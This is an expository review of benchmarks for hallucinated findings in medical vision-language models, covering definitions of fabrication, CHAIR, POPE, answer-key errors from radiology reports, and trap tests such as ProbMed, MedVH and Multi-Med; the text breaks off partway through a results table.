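# Benchmarks for Hallucination and Trustworthiness in Medical Vision-Language Models

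## What is a fabricated finding, and what do general benchmarks measure?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. In medicine, these models have two main uses. In visual question answering, the model answers a user's question about an image, such as "Is there a pneumothorax?" In report generation, the user supplies an image and a general instruction, and the model drafts the description that a radiologist would otherwise write. In both uses, the model can hallucinate, which means it writes fluent, medically plausible text that describes something not in the image. Researchers measure hallucination with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with an answer key and a scoring rule.

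The images may be X-rays, CT or MRI scans, ultrasound pictures or microscope slides. Each type is called an imaging modality. A finding is one observation that a reader makes from an image, such as "small left pleural effusion" (a little fluid around the left lung) or "no pneumothorax". A pneumothorax is air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors sometimes treat it by inserting a drainage tube through the chest wall.

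Suppose a patient has one frontal chest X-ray. It shows a small left pleural effusion, a large bulla (an air-filled pocket within the lung) at the top of the right lung, and a rib fracture that healed years ago. There is no pneumothorax. The radiologist compares the image with last month's X-ray and writes: "Small left pleural effusion, unchanged. Large right apical bulla. No pneumothorax." The radiologist leaves out the old fracture because it does not seem worth mentioning. Researchers use this text as the reference report and compare a model's report against it. The model receives only the new image.

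If the model answers "No" to the question about pneumothorax, it is right, but perhaps not because of anything in the image. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026), a chest X-ray benchmark, has 856 images, of which only 21 have a positive pneumothorax label, so a model that always said "No" would be right on nearly all of them. A correct answer can therefore lack visual grounding, meaning that it doesn't depend on what the image shows. Some papers use "grounding" differently, for a model's ability to mark the region a sentence refers to. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that software can locate a plausible patch of anatomy for a statement that nothing in that patch supports. The most extreme failure of visual grounding is the mirage, in which a model confidently describes an image that nobody supplied.

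### Kinds of error

A fabricated finding is one that a model reports but the image does not show. "Left pneumothorax" would be a clear example for this X-ray, because nothing on the left side resembles free air. Wang and Li note that an invented pneumothorax could lead to an unnecessary chest tube.

A draft that leaves out the small left effusion has an omission error. A draft that reports a small *right* effusion has the location wrong, and one that reports a *large* left effusion has the severity wrong. In the last two cases, the model has detected a real finding but described it incorrectly, so it makes sense to count these errors separately from fabrication.

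"Right apical pneumothorax" is harder to classify. There is a pocket of air at the top of the right lung, but it is a bulla, and the model has misnamed it. *RadMatch* (2026), a method for scoring reports finding by finding, treats this confusion as a single mischaracterised finding. A scorer that works from a list of labels would probably count the pneumothorax as a fabrication, because it is not on the list for this image, and may also count the missing bulla as an omission. If the model writes only "pneumothorax present", nobody can tell whether it misread the bulla on the right or invented a finding on the left.

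The statement "old healed rib fracture" is true, but a checker who has only the reference report cannot confirm it. It is therefore an unsupported finding, meaning that the evidence used for checking does not confirm it. Unsupported findings can be fabricated, but they can also be correct observations that a busy radiologist left out of the report.

Researchers disagree on which of these errors count as "hallucination". In their survey *Can We Trust AI Doctors?*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) include missed findings because they consider missed diagnosis one of the main clinical risks. Wang and Li also list omission as a type of hallucination. Zou and colleagues exclude it and look only at what the model wrote. Two published hallucination rates may therefore differ only because one includes missed findings.

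### Three meanings of "hallucination"

The disagreement goes beyond omissions. In April 2026, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) summarised a special report in one of its journals on the lack of a single, consistent definition of "machine hallucination". Nuclear medicine specialists had met the same problem a year earlier. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) adopted a narrow definition for that field, but it concerns AI-generated images containing realistic lesions that the reference scan lacks. For generated text, three working definitions are in use.

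The narrowest definition of a fabricated finding is a statement that the image contradicts. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls this "intrinsic" hallucination in image captions, and uses "extrinsic" for objects whose presence nobody can verify from the image.

A wider definition covers both by treating any statement the image does not support as a hallucination. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark built on everyday images, uses this definition and counts answers that are more specific than the picture allows as hallucinations. For example, "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the photograph shows a generic tropical beach, but "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background.

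The third definition uses the reference report, rather than the image, as the standard. In Wang and Li's automatic scoring, a fabrication is a finding absent from a set of labels that software extracted from the radiologist's text.

Applied to the example, the three definitions give different verdicts on the same draft:

| Sentence in the model's draft | Contradicts the image? | Lacks support in the image? | Missing from the reference report? |
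|---|---|---|---|
| "Left pneumothorax." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The left effusion is unchanged." | No | Yes | No |
| "Old healed rib fracture." | No | No | Yes |
| "No pneumothorax." | No | No | No |

The sentence about change happens to be true and matches the radiologist's wording, but the model had no earlier X-ray and so had no basis for the claim. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) therefore marks words such as "unchanged" as hallucinations when no prior study is available. The rib fracture, by contrast, can be checked against the image, and a comparison with the report also flags it.

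Even researchers who start from the image define hallucination differently. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, define it as information that nobody could derive from a single frontal chest X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier study, the patient's history or a reference to a side view. In one of their illustrated cases, a model reported a pneumothorax that was not there. They classed this as a false positive and kept "hallucination" for another model's comparison statements. The distinction makes some sense, because an X-ray can show a pneumothorax and the model merely misread it, whereas a single image cannot show a comparison. Still, "left pneumothorax" fails every column of the table, and Lim and colleagues would not count it as a hallucination. A low rate under their definition is therefore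 little evidence of how often a model invents disease. Zou and colleagues make nearly the opposite choice, including findings that conflict with the image and setting aside anything that the image alone cannot settle.

In *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, Kozłowski (2026) re-examined his own chest X-ray benchmark, which used the report-based definition, and stopped calling what it measured "hallucination". A radiologist's report may omit a visible finding or express it with uncertainty. The model may also state the same finding as the report in words that the label-extracting software fails to recognise, and the software makes other mistakes. Kozłowski prefers "automated report-label discordance", a clumsy term that describes what such a comparison measures.

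### How CHAIR and POPE work

Tests for hallucination began with everyday photographs, where the answer key is simpler. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It compares the objects that a caption names with the objects that people have marked in the photograph. It has two versions:

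CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

One of their examples is a photograph of a woman on the phone. A captioning model wrote that she was talking on a cell phone "while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. One of the three objects the caption names (person, phone, bench) is false, so its CHAIRi is 1/3 and its CHAIRs is 1. The caption scored higher on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, than a rival caption without the bench.

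The scoring uses a closed vocabulary, the 80 object types of MSCOCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. Rohrbach and colleagues added a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person, and made sure that "hot dog" does not count as a dog. Their answer key combines the outlines that annotators drew around objects with the captions that people wrote, because either source alone missed objects and inflated the error rate. They did not count omissions, reasoning that a caption is only a summary. On the main test set, the captioning models of 2018 hallucinated objects in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions.

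Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that CHAIR scores depended on how the request was worded. When they asked LLaVA, an early vision-language model, for "a short caption", 10.5% of the objects it named were hallucinated, compared with 18.8% when they asked for "a brief description". Their alternative, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), replaces free text with yes-or-no questions of the form "Is there a ___ in the image?"

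POPE uses 500 photographs with six questions each. Three ask about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. There are three ways of picking the absent ones:

- at random;
- from the objects most common in the whole collection;
- from the objects that most often appear together with what is in the picture, such as a keyboard where there is a laptop and a mouse.

The last version, which Li and colleagues call adversarial, is the hardest, because a model that relies on which objects usually appear together can guess wrong. InstructBLIP, the best of the 2023 models they tested, fell from 88.7% accuracy with random objects to 74.4% with adversarial ones.

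Half of the correct answers are "No", so a model that always answers "Yes" gets only 50% accuracy. LLaVA answered "Yes" to 99.1% of the adversarial questions and scored 50.8% accuracy, about the same as random guessing. POPE's main score, F1, penalizes this behavior less. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "Yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that the model affirms). A model that always answers "Yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

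POPE is still in use, although many of its labels are faulty. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, checked all 500 photographs by hand. Of the questions with the official answer "Yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and another 13.8% were too ambiguous to decide. With corrected labels, the model that had ranked first of 17 dropped to tenth. They also found that many models scored above 90% on both present and absent objects, which leaves little room to tell good models apart. Many of the errors that remain at that level may come from the labels. In *SpecLook* (November 2026), a paper on faster image-reading agents, 234 quick answers were wrong under the original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of them were right, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong.

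### What object tests leave out

A version of POPE for chest X-rays would be easy to write. It could ask, "Is there a pleural effusion in the image?" A model that correctly answered "yes" would get full marks, even if it would have gone on to give the wrong size and side for the effusion. Li and colleagues said they were leaving number, attributes and position to later work. *H-POPE* (2024) has since added object attributes, and MME-Hall, described in *Generate, but Verify* (2025), covers counting, position and colour. The gaps described below therefore apply to CHAIR and POPE, but not to every test on photographs.

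The most obvious gap in general benchmarks is their handling of negative findings. Captions rarely mention what a photograph lacks, but "no pneumothorax" is an ordinary and useful line in a report. CHAIR has no rule for such statements. Simple word matching would find "pneumothorax" in that line and score a correct statement as a hallucination, so Wang and Li added a step that looks for phrases like "no evidence of". POPE does test absences, since half its correct answers are "No", but only those its questions cover, whereas a model writing a report chooses which absences to mention.

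General benchmarks also do not measure whether a model reports change over time correctly. Each POPE question concerns one photograph, and a caption has no earlier picture to refer to. The patient in the example may need different treatment if the effusion has doubled since last month than if it has stayed the same, but a list of the objects present would be identical in both cases.

A yes-or-no answer can't express hedging. For statements that do hedge, *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* tells annotators to disregard the expression of doubt and judge the underlying claim. Under that rule, if there is no left pneumothorax, "possible left pneumothorax" is as wrong as "left pneumothorax". In a hospital the two mean different things, and a doctor may well order another X-ray in response to the first. Medical benchmarks have to choose how to treat uncertainty. Wang and Li do not penalise a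 model for mentioning a finding that the radiologist's report left uncertain. Kozłowski warns that counting a model's own hedged statements as negative is a decision rather than a neutral fact.

Neither test accounts for harm. CHAIR counts an invented bench the same as any other invented object, and the same arithmetic applied to the X-ray would make an imaginary healed rib fracture as bad as an imaginary pneumothorax. Zhu and colleagues object to carrying over the usual division of errors into objects, attributes and relations because it ignores clinical risk. *Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) instead grades errors by their likely effect on diagnosis. On its scale, a correct statement scores 1, a wrong size or location scores 0.4, an invented further lesion on an already abnormal image scores 0.2, and invented disease on a normal image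 scores 0. The false pneumothorax would score 0.2 here because the patient also has an effusion and a bulla, though the risk of an unnecessary chest tube may be no lower than for a patient with a normal image.

Some medical benchmarks use the broader term "trustworthiness", meaning whether people can rely on a model in practice. True findings are only part of that. CARES, a 2024 benchmark, divides trustworthiness into trustfulness, fairness, safety, privacy and robustness. A model could describe this X-ray without error and still do badly, for instance if it read the same findings less accurately in women than in men.

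## Who decides the right answer, and how reliable are the answer keys?

Many of POPE's labels are wrong, even though anyone can check whether a photograph contains a keyboard. Checking an X-ray for a small effusion takes a trained reader, whose time is expensive. Medical benchmark builders therefore limit their use of expert time, and where they save it largely determines the kinds of errors in the answer key. Some have clinicians look at every image. Others reuse text that a clinician wrote earlier for a different purpose, usually a figure caption or a radiology report, and leave the rest to software.

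### Keys made by people looking at the image

VQA-RAD is small and old, but researchers still use it. To build it, Lau, Gayen and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to write and answer questions about 315 images from an open archive of teaching cases, wording the questions as if to a colleague (*A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, 2018). The volunteers were medical students and fellows who had finished their core clinical rotations, and only one was applying to specialise in radiology. Because many were still in training, Lau and colleagues also gave them captions listing some of the findings.

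In a second round, the volunteers swapped images, rephrased each other's questions and answered them. Agreement between pairs of annotators, measured as F1, ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. For 280 question-answer pairs, the annotators disagreed about what the image showed, so the team consulted the archive's own data and an expert radiologist. A quarter of the free-form and rephrased questions never got a usable second opinion but were still included in the training and test sets.

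A model can also be tested on images it saw in training, because Lau and colleagues drew 300 test questions at random, then added 151 paraphrases, and each image has about ten questions. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) uses a different split for this reason. Another problem, noted in *BPI-MVQA*, is that many answers in the key mean the same thing but are worded differently. Lau and colleagues marked answers by hand and accepted both "right lung" and "right upper lobe" for "where is the lesion?", but an exact-match program would reject one of them.

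For SLAKE (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2021), physicians worked more on the images themselves. They outlined organs and diseases on 642 images, then chose questions from templates for each body part or rewrote them. The outlines let anyone inspect where a disease is supposed to be. Liu and colleagues also balanced the answers, so that the answer to "Is this a study of the abdomen?" is "no" as often as "yes". However, they don't report how often two physicians agreed, and 179 of the images are chest X-rays that kept the disease labels of an older collection. Most of the questions are about things like which organ is visible or what type of scan it is. Only 221 of the 2,070 test questions, counting English and Chinese together, fall under "abnormal", so a good SLAKE score is weak evidence that a model doesn't invent disease.

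*MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses 300 cases to test whether models notice missing or contradictory evidence, has the most careful procedure. Its images come from public collections, including VQA-RAD and SLAKE, but radiologists wrote every answer from scratch. Two radiologists independently chose the correct answer and the alternatives, drew a box around the relevant region, and graded how much harm a wrong answer could do. A senior radiologist then settled each disagreement and made the final decision on every field.

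Before that adjudication, the two had picked the same answer in 94.0% of cases and differed in about 18. Their kappa on the five-step harm scale was 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their boxes overlapped by 0.72 on average (1 would mean identical boxes). A fourth radiologist, who was from another hospital and had not helped write the questions, later matched the finished key on 95.3% of the original questions. On the other 14 or so, either that radiologist or the key is wrong. So even specialists who work from the image and choose from a short list of options differ on roughly one question in twenty.

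### Keys taken from captions and reports

Specialists spent a total of 60 hours on VQA-RAD's 3,515 questions. Producing hundreds of thousands of questions this way would be too expensive, so the large datasets start from existing text. According to *HEMM* (2024), PathVQA uses microscope images from pathology textbooks and digital libraries, and software generated its questions from the captions. *Vision–Language Model for Visual Question Answering in Medical Imagery* reports that PathVQA has 4,998 images and 32,799 question-answer pairs. PMC-VQA applies a similar method to figures in published medical papers and has about 227,000 questions on 149,000 images.

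A caption explains why an author included a figure, and much of its content may not be visible in the image. Lau and colleagues complained that an earlier caption-based challenge had questions so artificial that a human could not work out what they meant. In *OPENMEDREASON*, Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) build questions from captions and the surrounding article, and they list subtler faults. The caption may give a diagnosis without explaining it, the visual evidence may be incidental, or the question may be answerable from its wording alone. They instruct the language model that writes the questions to keep the diagnosis and key visual findings out of the wording, and they shuffle the options, but a language model also does much of the checking.

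In *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* (2025), five specialists reviewed a small sample of machine-written questions. They approved most of the questions that an automatic checker had accepted. Among those it had rejected, they confirmed several kinds of error, including questions with more than one plausible answer and text that did not match the image.

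*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to do this from radiology reports, with about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned each report into bullet points, then turned those into questions with four options. The researchers deliberately withheld the X-rays from GPT-4o so that it could not misdescribe them, but this means that any omissions or errors in the radiologist's report carry over into the answer key.

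Experts reviewed 120 early questions and found that 10.8% had several valid answers, 3.3% contained information that GPT-4o had made up, 6.7% included unnecessary comparisons, and 5% needed clinical corrections. The most common problem came from questions about absent findings. A pneumonia report may not mention dozens of other diseases, so if two of them are options for "Which of these is absent?", both are correct. Pal and colleagues then revised their instructions to GPT-4o and added checks, and a later study of 300 questions found only two errors.

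Two in 300 is a good result, but it seems inconsistent with another finding from the same work. Three radiology residents answered questions on 200 cases, and their answers matched the key only 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3% of the time. MedGemma, Google's 2025 medical model, reached 83.8%. Pal and colleagues interpret this as AI surpassing expert readers. They may be right, but the residents also agreed strongly with one another, as one would expect if some answers were evident from the report but not from the X-ray. The residents could equally have shared the same blind spots. In an earlier check of 200 questions, radiologists found only one whose content did not fit the X-ray, but judging whether a written question fits an image is easier than answering it. Having a panel of senior radiologists read the disputed X-rays without the reports would help settle which explanation is right.

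Generated questions may also carry clues to their answers, even when every answer in the key is correct. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only model on ReXVQA's public questions, and it beat the residents without seeing an X-ray. They attribute this to hidden cues in the questions and to patterns in how the benchmark is built.

Other answer keys contain only labels, with no questions. *CheXpert* (2019) introduced 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, along with software that searches the reports for 14 observations, such as pleural effusion. The software labels each observation "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", or leaves it blank. Researchers applied the same software to MIMIC-CXR, which has 377,110 images. People who need a yes-or-no key usually convert the blanks to "negative", which can introduce errors because a blank means only that the report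 didn't mention the observation.

### Drafts that experts correct

One compromise is to have a model draft the text and experts correct it. *Hallucination-Aware Multimodal Benchmark for Gastrointestinal Image Analysis with Large Vision-Language Models* (Khanal, Pokhrel and colleagues, MICCAI 2025) did this for 1,816 endoscopy images, which are taken by a camera passed into the gut. GPT-4o described each image, guided by 12 questions about features such as polyps, bleeding and inflammation. Four gastroenterologists then marked each sentence as hallucinated or not and corrected the hallucinated ones. Only 30.39% of the drafts were entirely correct.

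The finished key stays close to GPT-4o's phrasing. When Khanal and colleagues compared models' descriptions with the corrected text, GPT-4o scored 0.87 on a measure of word overlap, while none of the four other models scored above 0.32 before further training. They expected this and mention the bias. GPT-4o's lead was much smaller on their alternative score, which measures only whether a description answers the 12 questions correctly. It scored 86.0%, against 67.6% for the next best model without further training.

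That score depends on ChatGPT to extract the 12 answers from each description, which it did with an error rate of 4.29%. Khanal and colleagues corrected these errors by hand in the key but not in the tested models' answers. They argue that the errors should affect every model equally. I think they could hurt a model with unusual phrasing more, and the paper's figures don't rule this out.

### A nodule that the report leaves out

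Suppose that the X-ray with the small left effusion also shows a small nodule in the right lung, and that the radiologist overlooked it. The nodule is real and visible, but the report does not mention it. A model then looks at the X-ray and names the nodule. Its score depends on how the benchmark's builders made the key:

| How the key is made | What the key contains | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|
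| Clinicians write questions and answers (VQA-RAD) | Nothing, unless a volunteer asked about nodules | Not scored if nobody asked; wrong if a volunteer asked and answered "No" |
| Physicians outline diseases (SLAKE) | An outline, if the physician noticed the nodule | Right if there is an outline and a question about it; wrong if the physician missed it and the key has "No" |
| Software writes questions from the report (ReXVQA) | Possibly "nodule" as the answer to "Which of these is absent?" | Wrong on that question |
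| Software extracts labels from the report (CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR) | A blank, usually converted to "negative" | Marked as fabricating |
| A model drafts and experts correct (the endoscopy method, applied to X-rays) | Nothing, if the draft omitted it and the expert only repaired existing sentences | A mismatch with the corrected text, or not scored if no set question covers nodules |
| Radiologists write every field (MedVIGIL) | The nodule, if the case's one question concerns it and the radiologists saw it | Right if asked; otherwise not scored |

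Extracted labels are most harmful here because researchers use them to score free text, where a model can mention anything it sees. Catching findings that a radiologist missed is one of the better reasons to have such a model, but a model scored against these labels loses points for doing so. A model that has learned to omit what radiologists usually omit would score higher.

A model that invents a nodule also isn't penalized if the volunteer never asked about nodules. Answer keys built from a few questions per image can therefore miss both overlooked and invented findings.

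### How far reports and images disagree

In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019) found a large discrepancy between what radiologists see in chest X-rays and what they report, across 1,000 studies. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) compared labels from images with labels from reports for the 500 studies in CheXpert's test set. Five radiologists labelled each image without seeing the report, and the majority vote set the label. Another radiologist labelled the "impression", the summary at the end of each report, without seeing the images. With blanks counted as negative, the average kappa between the two sets of labels was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how one treats uncertain statements.

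Enlarged hearts show how a missing statement becomes a wrong label. The five radiologists found an enlarged heart in 151 of the 500 studies, but the label from the report was negative in 101 of these. Intensive care patients are X-rayed repeatedly, and their radiologists tend to mention a large heart only when something about it has changed. In other cases, the radiologist had described the heart in the body of the report but not in the impression. A model that correctly identified all 151 enlarged hearts would be marked as hallucinating 101 of them.

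Some of the disagreement comes from the labelling rules. The radiologist reading the reports was told to mark only the most specific condition. If a report mentioned fluid in the lungs (edema), that radiologist marked edema but not the broader category, "lung opacity", while the radiologists reading the images marked both.

There were also errors in the opposite direction. In 65 studies, the report listed a pleural effusion but the image labels did not, and the same was true of edema in 49 studies. The radiologists who wrote the reports often had earlier X-rays and the patient's history. They could write "trace residual" effusion because they knew where the fluid had been, whereas someone looking only at the new image saw too little to identify it. A model given only the new image has the same limitation. Under a report-based key, its answer of "no effusion" counts as an omission, while a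 guess of "effusion" without good evidence counts as correct.

Hedged wording such as "possible small right pleural effusion" also has to become a yes or a no, and the choice can greatly affect measured agreement. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, Jain and colleagues found a kappa of 0.46 (moderate agreement) when they resolved every uncertain statement in favour of agreement, and −0.01 (no agreement beyond chance) when they resolved every one against it. The true figure lies somewhere between the two.

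The labelling software seems to be a smaller problem. Measured against the image labels, the radiologist who read the reports had an average F1 of 0.47 to 0.56. The CheXpert software scored about 0.54, calculated from the differences that Jain and colleagues published, so a human reading the same text did no better. The information was mostly missing from the impressions. Their own program, VisualCheXbert, reached about 0.68 by learning to predict from the words of a report what the image probably shows. Its labels are better on average, but each is an educated guess made without the image, which is an awkward basis for deciding that another model has hallucinated.

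Some questions have no right answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audits the answer key of a text-only benchmark of medical calculations and finds misread values, faulty code, and questions that the patient's record cannot answer. One question asked for a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low. A physician checked seven of the suspect cases and agreed that all seven were wrong, though seven hand-picked cases cannot give an error rate. Under the original key, a model that says it cannot tell loses the point, while one that guesses the listed answer earns it. The paper proposes keeping such questions and changing the answer to "not available". The same change would suit an image question about change over time when there is no earlier image.

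### What wrong keys do to a ranking

Suppose that a share *e* of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions is wrong, and that these errors have nothing to do with the mistakes that models make. A model whose true accuracy is *a* will then have a measured accuracy of

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

The second term accounts for wrong answers that match a wrong key. With 10% of the keys wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, a model with 95% true accuracy scores 86%, and one with 90% scores 82%. Each five-point gap in true accuracy becomes a four-point gap in scores. In general, wrong keys multiply the gap between two models by 1 − 2*e*, which makes good models harder to tell apart but doesn't change their ranking.

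Errors from reports are not random in this way. In a set of 1,000 questions, for example, 50 might have the wrong key because a radiologist left out a visible finding. Model A reads images well. Model B relies more on what reports usually contain, so it tends to repeat the omissions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 950 questions with a correct key | 885 | 875 |
| Right answers on the 50 questions with a wrong key | 45 | 25 |
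| True accuracy | 93.0% | 90.0% |
| Measured accuracy | 89.0% | 90.0% |

On the 50 bad questions, Model A gets credit only for its 5 mistakes and Model B for its 25. Model A's three-point lead becomes a one-point deficit, even though only 5% of the keys are wrong. Each bad key can deny credit to one model and give it to the other, so in the worst case a share *e* of wrong keys shifts the gap by 2*e*, or ten points here. The shift will usually be much smaller, but nobody can tell how much smaller without finding the bad keys.

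Adding questions does not reduce the problem of wrong answer keys. VQA-RAD has 451 test questions, so for a model near 80% accuracy, chance alone gives a margin of about 3.7 percentage points either way, and somewhat more because a third of the questions are paraphrases. On ReXVQA's private test of 41,007 questions, the margin is about half a point. In 2025 Janus-Pro-7B scored 66.56% there and Qwen2.5-VL scored 65.55%, a gap of about one point that looks too large to be chance. But if the two errors in 300 are typical, about 0.7% of the keys are wrong, which could shift a gap by up to 1.3 points. MedGemma's lead of nearly 17 points over both models is far too large for errors at that rate to explain.

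When two models have close scores, experts need to recheck only the questions on which their answers differ, because an error in the answer key affects both scores equally when the models give the same answer. A radiologist could re-read the images for the questions where they differ, without seeing the report or either model's answer, and correct any errors in the key.

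## How do question-answering tests catch findings that are not there?

To catch fabricated findings, a test has to give the model a chance to agree with something false. If the questions cover only findings that are present, a model can miss findings but has little opportunity to invent them, even when the answer key is reliable. Some tests therefore name a finding that the patient does not have. Others attach an unrelated image, or word the question as if the false finding were already established.

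### Pairing a real finding with an invented one

POPE scores each yes-or-no question separately, so a model that always answers "yes" still gets half right. Yan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Worse than Random?*, fixed this problem with ProbMed, a set of 57,132 yes-or-no questions about 6,303 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. They pair each question about something real with one about something invented. For the X-ray with the small left effusion, a pair could be "Is there a pleural effusion?" (yes) and "Is there a lung abscess?" (no). The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, and if an image has several findings, it must get every pair right.

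For most of the images, GPT-4 extracted the real findings from figure captions, and software picked the invented ones at random. An "invented" finding could therefore occasionally be visible in the image but missing from the caption. Two medically trained reviewers checked 1,090 question-answer pairs and judged 97.8% of them correct.

Someone who answers by flipping a coin gets one pair right with probability

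½ × ½ = ¼

and gets an image with *k* findings right with probability (¼)^*k*, which is about 6% for two findings. A normal image has no real finding to pair, so it gets a single question about an invented one, and the coin is right half the time.

Paired scoring lowered GPT-4o's overall score from 76.3% to 55.6% and LLaVA-v1's from 55.8% to 19.3%. On questions about findings, the three commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro) scored between 27.9% and 35.2%, below the 35.7% that Yan and colleagues give for random guessing. On questions about the position of a finding, GPT-4o scored 24.1%, compared with their figure of 36.5% for random guessing.

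The chance figure for positions looks too high. Normal images get no position questions, and each remaining image in that category has at least one pair, so by the rule above random guessing cannot average more than 25%. GPT-4o did poorly on positions, but not worse than random guessing. Its score was about the same as guessing, or slightly better if many images have several positions.

A score far below chance also doesn't mean that a model is worse at recognizing findings than random guessing. On brain CT scans, 46.6% of LLaVA-v1's individual answers about findings were right, yet it didn't get a single image right. Random answers would have gotten both questions right in some pairs, so a score of zero suggests that the model gave the same answer to both questions in nearly every pair.

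### What a correct "no" proves

Models from late 2025 still have a bias toward answering "yes". Wang and Li asked six models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The correct answer was "yes" for 79% of the questions, so a model that always answered "yes" would be wrong 21% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash nearly always answered "yes" and was wrong 20.8% of the time, compared with 29.8% for GPT-5.1. Gemini's lower error rate therefore doesn't show that it hallucinates less. Balanced accuracy corrects for this bias by averaging sensitivity, the share of present findings that the model affirms, and specificity, the share of absent findings that it denies. A model that always gives the same answer gets 50%. Gemini 3 Flash got 52.7% and GPT-5.1 got 74.2%.

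Qwen2-VL, an older open model, had the opposite bias. It correctly denied 88.8% of absent findings, which sounds like good resistance to fabrication, but it affirmed only 20.8% of present ones. Suppose that 10% of patients have an effusion and that these rates apply to it. After Qwen2-VL answers "no", the probability of an effusion is

(0.10 × 0.792) ÷ (0.10 × 0.792 + 0.90 × 0.888) ≈ 9%

The "no" is correct for most patients, but it lowers the probability that the finding is present by only one percentage point. A correct "no" is good evidence of visual grounding only if the same model answers "yes" when the finding is there, or changes its answer when someone erases the lesion from the image. The choice of invented finding also matters, because a rare disease picked at random is easier to deny than one that often accompanies what the image shows.

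A wrong "yes" can also have more than one cause. *MedProb* (2026) trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. In one example, the model correctly described a lobulated shape and a cartilage-like colour, wrongly attributed them to disease, and answered "yes". The probe, reading an intermediate layer, gave the right answer. The network had encoded the information it needed, and the error arose later, as it produced the text. Better visual perception would not have prevented this fabricated finding.

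### Unrelated images and impossible questions

A yes-or-no question at least allows the model to deny the finding. Real users often ask questions that take it for granted, such as "Where is the effusion?" Gu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *MedVH*, tested this with multiple-choice questions in which one option rejects the question. They used three kinds of trap, with 500 questions each:

- **Wrong image.** They replace the image with an unrelated one, such as a retinal photograph or an X-ray of another body part.
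- **No valid option.** They remove the correct answer and add "None of the above".
- **False clinical premise.** They ask where the effusion is, for example, when the X-ray shows none. The correct option states that the question contains a clinically incorrect premise.

*MedVH* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the public release of the dataset, gives a sample wrong-image question about how to treat the disease in the lower left of the lung. Two of the options list treatments, but the correct option is "This is not a suitable question for this image."

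In 2024, GPT-4V rejected 97.8% of the wrong images but only 35.6% of the false premises. False premises are harder to catch because noticing that an effusion is absent requires reading the X-ray, whereas telling a retina from a chest takes almost no medical knowledge. GPT-4V could also reject questions shown with the right image, and it answered only 24.4% of those correctly. Gu and colleagues attribute this to weak medical knowledge, but the model may also have rejected good questions too readily, which would inflate the 97.8%.

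The wording of the options also affects scores. LLaVA scored 47.8% on the questions with no valid option, compared with 24.4% for GPT-4V, because it tended to choose "None of the above" in general. On wrong images, where the rejecting option was worded differently, it scored 1.4%. When Gu and colleagues changed that wording to "None of the above", its score rose considerably.

In another test, the model received a suggested answer and had to explain why it was right or wrong. MiniGPT disagreed with 93.8% of the wrong suggestions and 95.0% of the correct ones, so it rejected nearly all suggestions whether or not they were correct. GPT-4V disagreed with 74.6% of the wrong suggestions and 53.4% of the correct ones, so it had some ability to tell them apart, but not much.

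### Multi-Med

Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, extended these traps beyond radiology. Their benchmark, Multi-Med, has 1,000 items covering CT, MRI, chest X-rays, pathology images and electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are plots of the heart's electrical activity. There are 250 questions of each of four types. For the X-ray with the effusion and no pneumothorax, they could look like this:

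- **Baseline:** "Which side is the effusion on?"
- **Modality mismatch:** the same question, attached to an ECG.
- **Incorrect premise:** "How large is the pneumothorax?" The false claim is only implied.
- **False suggestion:** "This X-ray shows a pneumothorax. What should the doctor do next?" The claim is explicit.

The ten models answered the following percentages correctly:

| Model | Baseline | Modality mismatch | Incorrect premise | False suggestion | Overall |
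|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 38.0 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 99.2 | 83.2 | 34.4 | 70.2 |
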